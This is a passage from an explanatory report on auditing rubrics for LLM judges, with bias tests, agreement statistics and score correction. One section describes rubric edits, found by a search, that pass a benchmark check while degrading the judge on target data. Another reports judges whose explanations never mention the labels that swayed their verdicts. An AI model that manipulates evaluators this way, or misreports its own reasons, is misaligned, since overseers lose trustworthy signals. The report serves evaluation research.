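The top three criteria reward the same feature. If the staff kept only one of them, the replies would tie at 4 points each, and if they dropped all three, the short reply would win 4 points to 2. Here is a revised rubric, applied to the same two replies.

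| Revised criterion | Points available | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether the reader can renew the book | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the correct return date | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains how to reserve the book again | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves out rules that don't affect this request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The revision replaces "comprehensive" with a list of the facts a complete answer needs, so extra words earn points only if they supply one of those facts. It also scores "correct" and "polite" separately. Under the original wording, a correct but curt reply would have scored zero on that line, the same as a polite but wrong one.

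In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured the effect of bundling several requirements into one criterion. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional award their points for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria with equal shares of the points, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. An answer that met one of three alternatives went from full points to a third of them, and an answer that met two of three joint requirements went from no points to two thirds.

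Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them. But when two judges each graded six models under both versions, neither judge's ranking changed. Bundling had changed all six scores by similar amounts, so most of the error cancelled. Dixit and Hosseini add that the doctor who wrote the criterion may have meant "at least one of" literally.

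Overlapping criteria aren't always a mistake. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria while playing different roles, then deletes exact duplicates, which the judge might otherwise count more than once. It keeps criteria that are merely similar, because agreement between roles may mean that a criterion is important. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instead filters out redundant criteria and adjusts the weights so that correlated ones don't count too heavily. In a rubric written by hand, stating an important feature once and giving it more points is simpler.

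Correlated scores don't prove that two criteria overlap, because a grader's general impression of an answer can affect every mark, which is known as a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 AI judges that marked essays on several criteria. Its size varied widely between judges, but on two sets of essays where people and judges used the same marking scheme, no judge showed a larger effect than the more affected of the two human raters. A judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift depending on which others it assesses at the same time, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes.

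Having a model write the rubric doesn't avoid these problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that model-written criteria tend to emphasise surface features such as format and length and neglect requirements that the task only implies. In one study it cites, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

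### The order of scores and criteria

Xu and colleagues measured how much six open-weight judges favour a score because of its position in the rubric's list. They rotated the five score definitions through ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

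A judge that favours the last option will tend to score generously if the rubric lists its scores from 1 to 5. Much of this inflation cancels out when both candidates are scored with the same list, but not if the staff reverse the list between scoring prompt A and prompt B. The choice of scale has a similar effect. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

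The order of the criteria also affects the scores when the judge scores several in one call. Xu and colleagues found that moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

They also ranked four answers to each prompt, once using the usual order of scores and once using the average over the rotated orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position preference probably explains only part of this, since even the nearly neutral GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. With a fixed order and no randomness, a judge gives whole-number scores that often tie, and averaging over ten orders breaks those ties.

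Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its position preference. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the preference by about a third. Averaging over several random orders worked as well as a balanced rotation, and three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as ten did. The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong position preference, and the study didn't include the newest commercial models.

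### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Chen and colleagues cite a study of safety judges as evidence that wording alone can change a verdict. In that study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and had them call the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers then rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning: they rearranged sentences, swapped words for synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moved exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite left the policy's force, scope, exceptions and thresholds unchanged.

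Weng and colleagues took the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite and subtracted the share that changed on a plain rerun. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Judge | Changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
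| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions changed about one in eleven of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the rerun rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the group, showed no changes beyond its rerun rate. Without the rerun figures, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked far more sensitive to wording than it was.

On the clear cases alone, rewording changed between 2.7% and 6.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts beyond the rerun rate. This is better evidence than the figure Weng and colleagues stress, that 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. If changes fell at random, about 30% would be of this type, because half the cases in the main sample were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite in the count kept the meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, although rewording had no measurable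 effect on its verdicts.

The study's figures don't support its further claim that judges react to meaningless and meaningful changes "with comparable strength". Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were plainly responding to the policy's content. Merely rewording the policy had a much smaller effect.

Even so, a few percentage points is as large as many differences between prompts. Results from one rubric also don't carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second policy.

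### Preference drift

A team that edits its rubric usually checks the new version against a set of human labels. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rubric can pass this check and still make the judge much worse on the material it will actually grade. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

Each test used two sets of answer pairs in which people had already marked the better answer. The benchmark set represents the data a team uses to check its rubric, and the target set represents the data the team then uses the judge on. The judge was always Qwen3-14B, and only the wording of the rubric changed. Accuracy is the share of pairs where the judge agreed with the human label.

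| Test | Benchmark accuracy, original → edited | Target accuracy, original → edited | Target accuracy after tuning on the benchmark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

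In the third test, accuracy on the target set fell by 27.9 percentage points, to just above chance, while accuracy on the benchmark rose slightly. A team that looked only at the benchmark would have adopted the new rubric.

These edits came from a search designed to find such cases, so 27.9 points isn't an estimate of the effect of an ordinary revision. In the last column, the researchers improved the rubric using only the benchmark, which is closer to normal practice. The change in target accuracy then ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 4.7. Ordinary revision can therefore cause drift too, but it was much smaller and not always harmful.

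Reading the edited rubrics wouldn't have exposed the problem. In blind comparisons, both people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals. In one example, each edited criterion looked reasonable, but together they put more weight on brevity, and the judge switched from a fuller answer to a minimal one that left out useful information.

Models trained on the judge's labels also picked up the shift. Ding and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on labels made with the original rubric and another on labels made with the edited one. When they trained and tested on target data, an outside judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the edited-rubric copy in 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons. When they used benchmark data for both, it preferred that copy in 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the two rubrics had been about equally accurate on that data. DeepSeek-V3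 had also written the rubric edits, but separate scoring models also favoured the original-rubric copy.

Common safeguards helped unevenly. A majority vote of three judges reduced the largest drop only from 27.9 points to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark cut the 9.5-point drop on Ultra-Real to 4.3 but did not reduce the 27.9-point drop.

### Six rounds of revision

Wahi tried to improve a judge that rated the code in 54 software directories on a scale of 1 to 5. In each round, Wahi changed the judge's instructions and counted how often its rating exactly matched a reference rating.

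| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reason before score, same rubric | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

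Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content produced no clear improvement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric the same but made the judge write its reason before its score. A language model produces text in sequence, so a reason written after the score can't influence it. Wahi concludes that restricting the output's format works better than putting advice in the rubric.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The gain was five directories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Even if the change corrected five ratings and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in 16. Because a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, most of the table measures agreement between two models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* offers some independent support. In its experiments, telling judges to give a verdict without an explanation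 generally made them less consistent on easier questions, but had mixed results on harder ones.

A sensible revision to the rubric can fail to improve agreement. Most people would try stricter definitions and explicit score limits, but the only way to find out whether these help is to measure agreement again.

### An audit routine

Before looking at the rubric, the staff write down what they want from an answer. For the renewal questions, a reader should learn whether she can keep the book and what to do next. They then match each criterion to one of these goals. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) scores these matches by having a model, in the role of five different experts, rate every criterion against every goal from 0 to 3. A criterion that scores low against all the goals is a candidate for removal. The method also adds decoys, such as generic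 statements about quality, to check that the ratings separate real criteria from ones that only sound plausible. Two librarians could rate the criteria and decoys themselves on paper.

Auditors should also look for goals that no criterion covers. Dixit and Hosseini had five models inspect HealthBench Professional, and in 89.1% of the conversations a majority of the models found a missing requirement. Models are unreliable auditors, though. The share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6% across models, and the models often disagreed about which ones were bundled. A person should therefore check the faults that a model lists.

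Next, the staff check whether each criterion's scores rise with length. For every question, they subtract A's score on that criterion from B's, and A's word count, which they already log, from B's. They then calculate the correlation between the two differences across all the questions. If "is comprehensive" has a correlation of 0.8 and "tells the reader what to do next" has 0.1, the staff examine the first more closely. It may still be sound, because an answer that covers more of what the reader needs will often be longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, yet a writer who averaged 234 characters outscored one who averaged 538. To find out whether a criterion rewards coverage or filler, the staff can run the padded control pairs through it. If the padded copies pass more often than the originals, the criterion rewards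 filler.

The third check is to reword and reorder the rubric. The staff write three versions that two colleagues agree mean the same thing, including one that moves any exceptions. They also shuffle the order of the scores and criteria. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also varies the score labels and the mark attached to a sample answer. The staff then rerun the original rubric unchanged to see how much the results vary between identical runs.

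The audit should look at the gap between the candidates. Suppose B's lead is 4 points under the original wording and 5, 1 and −2 under the other three, while rerunning the same wording changes it by less than a point. B's lead then depends on how the staff happened to phrase the rubric. They should report the whole range, because picking the version that gives the clearest winner would add another source of luck.

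The fourth check uses human labels from the target domain, which for the library means labels on both prompts' answers to real readers' questions. Agreement on a public benchmark can't replace this, as the drift study shows. The labelled questions should also differ from those the staff used while revising the rubric. With 100 labelled answers and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a collapse like the one in the SafeRLHF-RMB test, but too small to detect a loss of 4 or 5 points.

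Finally, the staff freeze the rubric before they compare the prompts. They save the exact text, the order of scores and criteria, the rating scale, the output format and the version of the judge model. If any of these changes later, they score both prompts again. They keep the rubric's version number in their records, not in the judge's prompt. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, though some of these might have changed on a rerun anyway.

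### What an audit can't detect

An audit compares the rubric with the goals people wrote down and the labels they gave, so it can't reveal a mistake in either. If the staff never thought about readers with poor English, the audit won't show that the rubric ignores plain language. If the librarians who label the answers favor long ones, a criterion that rewards length will match their labels. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) describes this tendency in human essay graders and reports that the scores of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, followed length less closely than the human scores did.

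A judge can also agree with human labels for the wrong reason. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that judges blind to the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time may therefore be responding to something that only tends to accompany good answers, and the agreement could disappear when a new prompt changes the style.

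A judge can still misapply a sound rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training gave credit for a criterion and three stronger judges all refused it. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the specific claim. Splitting criteria that combine several requirements might prevent some of the partial matches, but clearer wording can't stop a judge from being lenient with one candidate more often than the other.

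## Testing a judge and changing how it judges

Researchers test whether a judge applies its rubric evenly by giving it answers whose relative quality they know and checking whether anything other than quality changes its verdicts.

### Inserted-cue tests

The tester starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, then adds one irrelevant feature, called a cue. The cue might be an invented citation, bold headings or a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer answer B. It doesn't change which answer is better, so a changed verdict suggests that the judge is biased.

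In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain rerun and call the remainder the excess. Weng and colleagues did the same subtraction for reworded policies. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points. Suppose the library's staff add an invented citation to the worse answer in 200 pairs, and 24 verdicts change with the citation and 10 change on a rerun. The excess is 12% − 5% = 7 points. The effect would not count as a bias, because the interval on 200 pairs runs from about 1 to 13 points.

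The result of a bias test also depends on which answer contains the cue. If a judge dislikes emotional language, adding it to the worse answer won't lower the judge's accuracy, because the judge was going to reject that answer anyway. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added several of their cues to each answer in turn. They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The five language models from 2026 were less biased than the decision models, and their verdicts hardly changed when the answers swapped places.

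Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found that cues raised the accuracy of AI judges of computer code when they favoured the correct code and lowered it when they favoured the other. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

A cue must also be irrelevant to the answer's quality. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had six judges score single answers and concluded that they generally resist bias, because most answers with cues scored lower than clean ones. But some of the cues were real faults, such as a factual error or a wrong reference, which a good judge should mark down. Adding authoritative references lowered a GPT-4o judge's average score from 9.12 to 3.94. This drop is hard to reconcile with the study's selection rule, which kept an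 altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge had given it at least 9.

### Twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench

In March 2026, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced *JudgeBiasBench*, a benchmark that covers 12 types of cue. Seven are stylistic: length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. Two add misleading context, one changes the order of the answers, and two mention the author's gender or race.

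The pairs come from a collection in which people had marked the better answer. For the stylistic cues, a model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The benchmark then counts only verdicts that were correct before the change:

bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong ÷ verdicts that were correct at first

This rule keeps a judge's ordinary mistakes out of the count, because a wrong verdict on a question the judge couldn't answer correctly anyway isn't evidence that the cue had an effect. The table gives the rate for seven of the 18 judges and the net fall in accuracy, which is calculated from the published counts.

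| Judge | All 12 cues | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 10.3 points |
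| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 21.5 points |
| Prometheus 7B | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 20.0 points |

The last column is much smaller for the strong judges because their verdicts changed in both directions. With the cues in place, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became correct. The benchmark doesn't subtract the changes that would occur on a rerun without the cues, so its rate includes random variation. A judge that ignored every cue but changed 10% of its verdicts at random would score about 10%. Claude's two counts differ by more than chance would explain, so the cues did bias it, but 10.2% probably overstates the bias.

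For the stylistic and identity cues, however, the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer after the change. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had spoiled the better answer, but also any in which the cue had led Gemini to choose the worse one. The remaining pairs may therefore be too easy for judges similar to Gemini.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most teams don't run tests like these. They report how often the judge agrees with people, which can be high even when the judge has little skill. Suppose librarians prefer prompt B on 80 of 100 questions and the judge picks B on 90. If the judge chose its 90 at random, it would still agree with the librarians on 74% of questions on average (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

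Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the judge and the librarians agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ 0.26, or 0.23. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

Norman and colleagues calculated both figures for their 21 judges on MT-Bench. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points.

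Chance explains only part of that gap. When Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement, they left out comparisons that people had called a tie, but they appear to have included them in κ. Soumik tested five of the same judges on a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons and included ties in both figures.

| Judge | Agreement without human ties (Norman) | Agreement with ties (Soumik) | κ (Norman) | κ (Soumik) |
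|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 66.0% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 65.0% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 63.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.36 |

For every judge except Claude, the two studies give nearly the same κ, although raw agreement differs by 17 to 19 points. With ties counted, the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 20 points instead of 38. Roughly half of the published gap therefore reflects chance, and most of the rest probably reflects the missing ties. A team that reports agreement should also report κ and say how it treated ties.

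A judge's κ on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its κ on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where its κ was 0.28.

κ also doesn't show which candidate the judge's errors favour. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest κ on MT-Bench, at 0.49, but its first-slot win rate was 9.4 percentage points away from 50%, the third-largest gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower κ, but its first-slot win rate was very close to 50%.

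### Reasons that leave out the cue

Another common check is to read the judge's explanations. If the stated reason for choosing an answer is its clarity, the staff may conclude that nothing else influenced the choice.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how labels affect an AI judge's choices. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt labelled each text with when it had been written or who had written it. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

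| Judge and texts | Labels swapped | First text chosen with the favoured label | First text chosen with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 and 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 2025 and 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert and unknown | 62% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human and language model | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 77% | 73% |

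In the first row, the labels changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts. The true number could be higher, because 30 is the net change and opposite changes cancel. The 4-point difference in the last row could easily be chance. In every condition, 0% of the explanations mentioned the label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

Preferring a recent answer can be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 may be out of date. But a judge that used the date for this reason could have said so. The required format also put the explanation after the verdict, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. Two judges are a small sample, and both have newer successors.

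*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, changed verdicts and acknowledged cues, but tests a wider range of cues. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes checking whether both the verdict and the explanation stay the same when only the cue changes. So for the library, reading explanations may reveal a misunderstood lending rule, but only changing the cue can show whether the cue affected the verdict.

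### Looking inside the judge

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues looked for signs of bias in these activations. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, with and without seven types of cue. Each type had a favourable version, such as "This response has been carefully revised", and an unfavourable one, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful.

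Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even with two cues that backfired left out of the averages. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, a note saying that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered its score by nearly half a point.

For three models with public weights, Xu and colleagues compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue. Each type of cue tended to shift the activations in its own direction, and the pattern became clearer in later layers. They then changed the activations directly while the model was judging:

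new activations = original activations + strength × bias direction

Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue to the judge's activations on a clean answer lowered the score as if the cue were present. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to the original. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. The direction for a different cue had a smaller effect than the matching one but a larger effect than a random change, which suggests that the biases partly overlap.

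This shows that changing these activations is enough to produce or remove much of the biased scoring. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on this route alone, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They use the intervention as an experiment and don't propose it as a remedy.

The activations also helped predict which scores a cue would lower by at least a point. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple detector that used them had an AUC of 0.82. This means it had an 82% chance of rating a randomly chosen lowered score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fair one; guessing would give 50%. A language model that read the text instead had an AUC of 0.63. A more complex activation detector did better on the benchmarks used in training (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

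The test used new questions but no new types of cue, so the detector might miss an unfamiliar bias. A team also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that activations recorded before the verdict also predict position flips in four judges, but it didn't test whether those activations cause the flips.

### Training a judge to resist cues

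*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also tried to remove biases by training. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B many examples in which the worse answer had an attractive cue, and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the cue examples lowered the rate only to 20.7%.

However, the trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with misleading cues. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The trained judge may have learned that the answer with the cue is usually the worse one, which was true of most of its training examples. If so, it could mark down a good answer for having headings or a citation. This could be tested by putting the cues on the better answers, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

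### Changing the procedure

Most teams can't retrain a commercial judge, but they can change how they ask it for a verdict. Soumik compared several procedures on the 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping meant judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie. The rubric had five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Step-by-step reasoning made the judge write an analysis before its verdict. The combined method used all three. The table shows each procedure's agreement with people, counting ties.

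| Judge | Plain instructions | Swapping | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

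Claude gained 11.5 points with the combined method and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5. Both gains remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but Llama's gain of 4.5 points does not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain, though 400 comparisons are too few to reliably detect an improvement of less than 4 or 5 points.

Soumik also tried repeated sampling, which takes the majority of three verdicts from the same judge at different randomness settings, but left it out of the main analysis. Repeated sampling can reduce random variation, but not a preference the judge shows every time.

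Some of the gains may come from calling more ties. People called a tie in 97 of the 400 comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 under the plain instructions and 65 under the combined method. Calling more ties can raise agreement even if the judge is no better at choosing between unequal answers. This can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude went from 98 ties to 50.

The results were different on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and a tie counts as a mistake. Swapping lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%, and the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't turn disagreements into ties, raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%. The losses from swapping are partly due to the scoring rule, since a win rate would count a tie as half a win for the better answer.

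### Why higher agreement doesn't prove lower bias

Like overall accuracy, an agreement rate can hide mistakes that favour one candidate. Suppose readers prefer candidate A on 50 questions and candidate B on another 50. One judge makes 15 mistakes in each group, so it agrees with readers 70% of the time and gives B the correct win rate of 50%. Another judge makes 20 mistakes, all on questions where readers prefer A. It agrees with readers 80% of the time but gives B a win rate of 70%.

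Soumik's control pairs show that agreement and bias can rise together. The combined method increased agreement the most for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also moved both judges towards padded answers. Claude's preference for markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

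In JudgeBiasBench, two scoring models built on Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. The library's staff should therefore rerun the control pairs, as well as check agreement, after changing a judge's procedure.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

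The nine judges that Kohli tested were much closer to the second case. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method could use the correct answers.

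The table compares the panel with its best member on three sets of questions.

| Question set | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% (Qwen3-32B) |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Panels can still be useful. On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, and the panel beat that by 4.5 points. Kohli notes that an earlier study favouring panels, by Verga and colleagues (2024), compared them with the average judge. The best judge differed between question sets, and finding it requires trusted labels. A team without those labels may do better with a panel than with one judge chosen at random.

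The preferences of judges on a panel cancel out only where they differ, and a majority vote can strengthen a preference the judges share. Suppose nine judges each pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. The majority will pick the longer answer about 73% of the time, because voting removes random variation that had partly hidden the preference. Reporting the average share of votes instead would keep the figure at 60%, which is still biased.

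Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both language models and typed decision models. The library's staff should therefore run the control pairs through the whole panel and check its combined verdict. Testing each judge separately doesn't show how much bias remains after the vote.

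## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Swapping the order of answers, improving the rubric and using a panel of judges won't remove all of a judge's errors. Researchers can still have people label a sample of answers, measure how often the judge gets them wrong, and use that error rate to correct the final score, though the individual verdicts stay the same.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

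A judge's pass rate *p* is related to the true accuracy θ by *p* = Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J is Youden's J and q₀ is the judge's specificity. Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The numerator subtracts the pass rate the judge would give if every answer were wrong. Dividing by J then reverses the shrinkage caused by the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for reporting judged scores. The library's staff would apply it as follows to prompt B, whose true accuracy is 66% in the earlier example.

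1. A librarian labels a random 200 of B's answers and finds 140 correct and 60 incorrect.
2. The judge passes 126 of the 140 correct answers, so its sensitivity q₁ is 0.9. It fails 42 of the 60 incorrect ones, so its specificity q₀ is 0.7.
3. The judge then grades 2,000 more of B's answers and passes 69.6% of them.
4. The corrected accuracy is (0.696 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.396 ÷ 0.6 = 66%.

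The answer is exactly right only because the invented sample reproduces the judge's true error rates. Estimates from a real sample of 200 would be off by a few percentage points, and the formula would magnify that difference.

### Why a small J makes the correction unstable

Because the formula divides by J, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 10 points when J is 0.1. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources:

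standard error = (1 ÷ J) × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the labelled sample. For prompt B the standard error is 4.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 75%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, J would be 0.2 and the interval would be about 30% to 100%. When J is close to zero, its estimate can be negative, and the corrected accuracy can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

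An estimate from the librarian's 200 labels alone has a standard error of only 3.2 points. The staff would have estimated B's accuracy more precisely by ignoring the judge and reporting the share of labelled answers that were correct.

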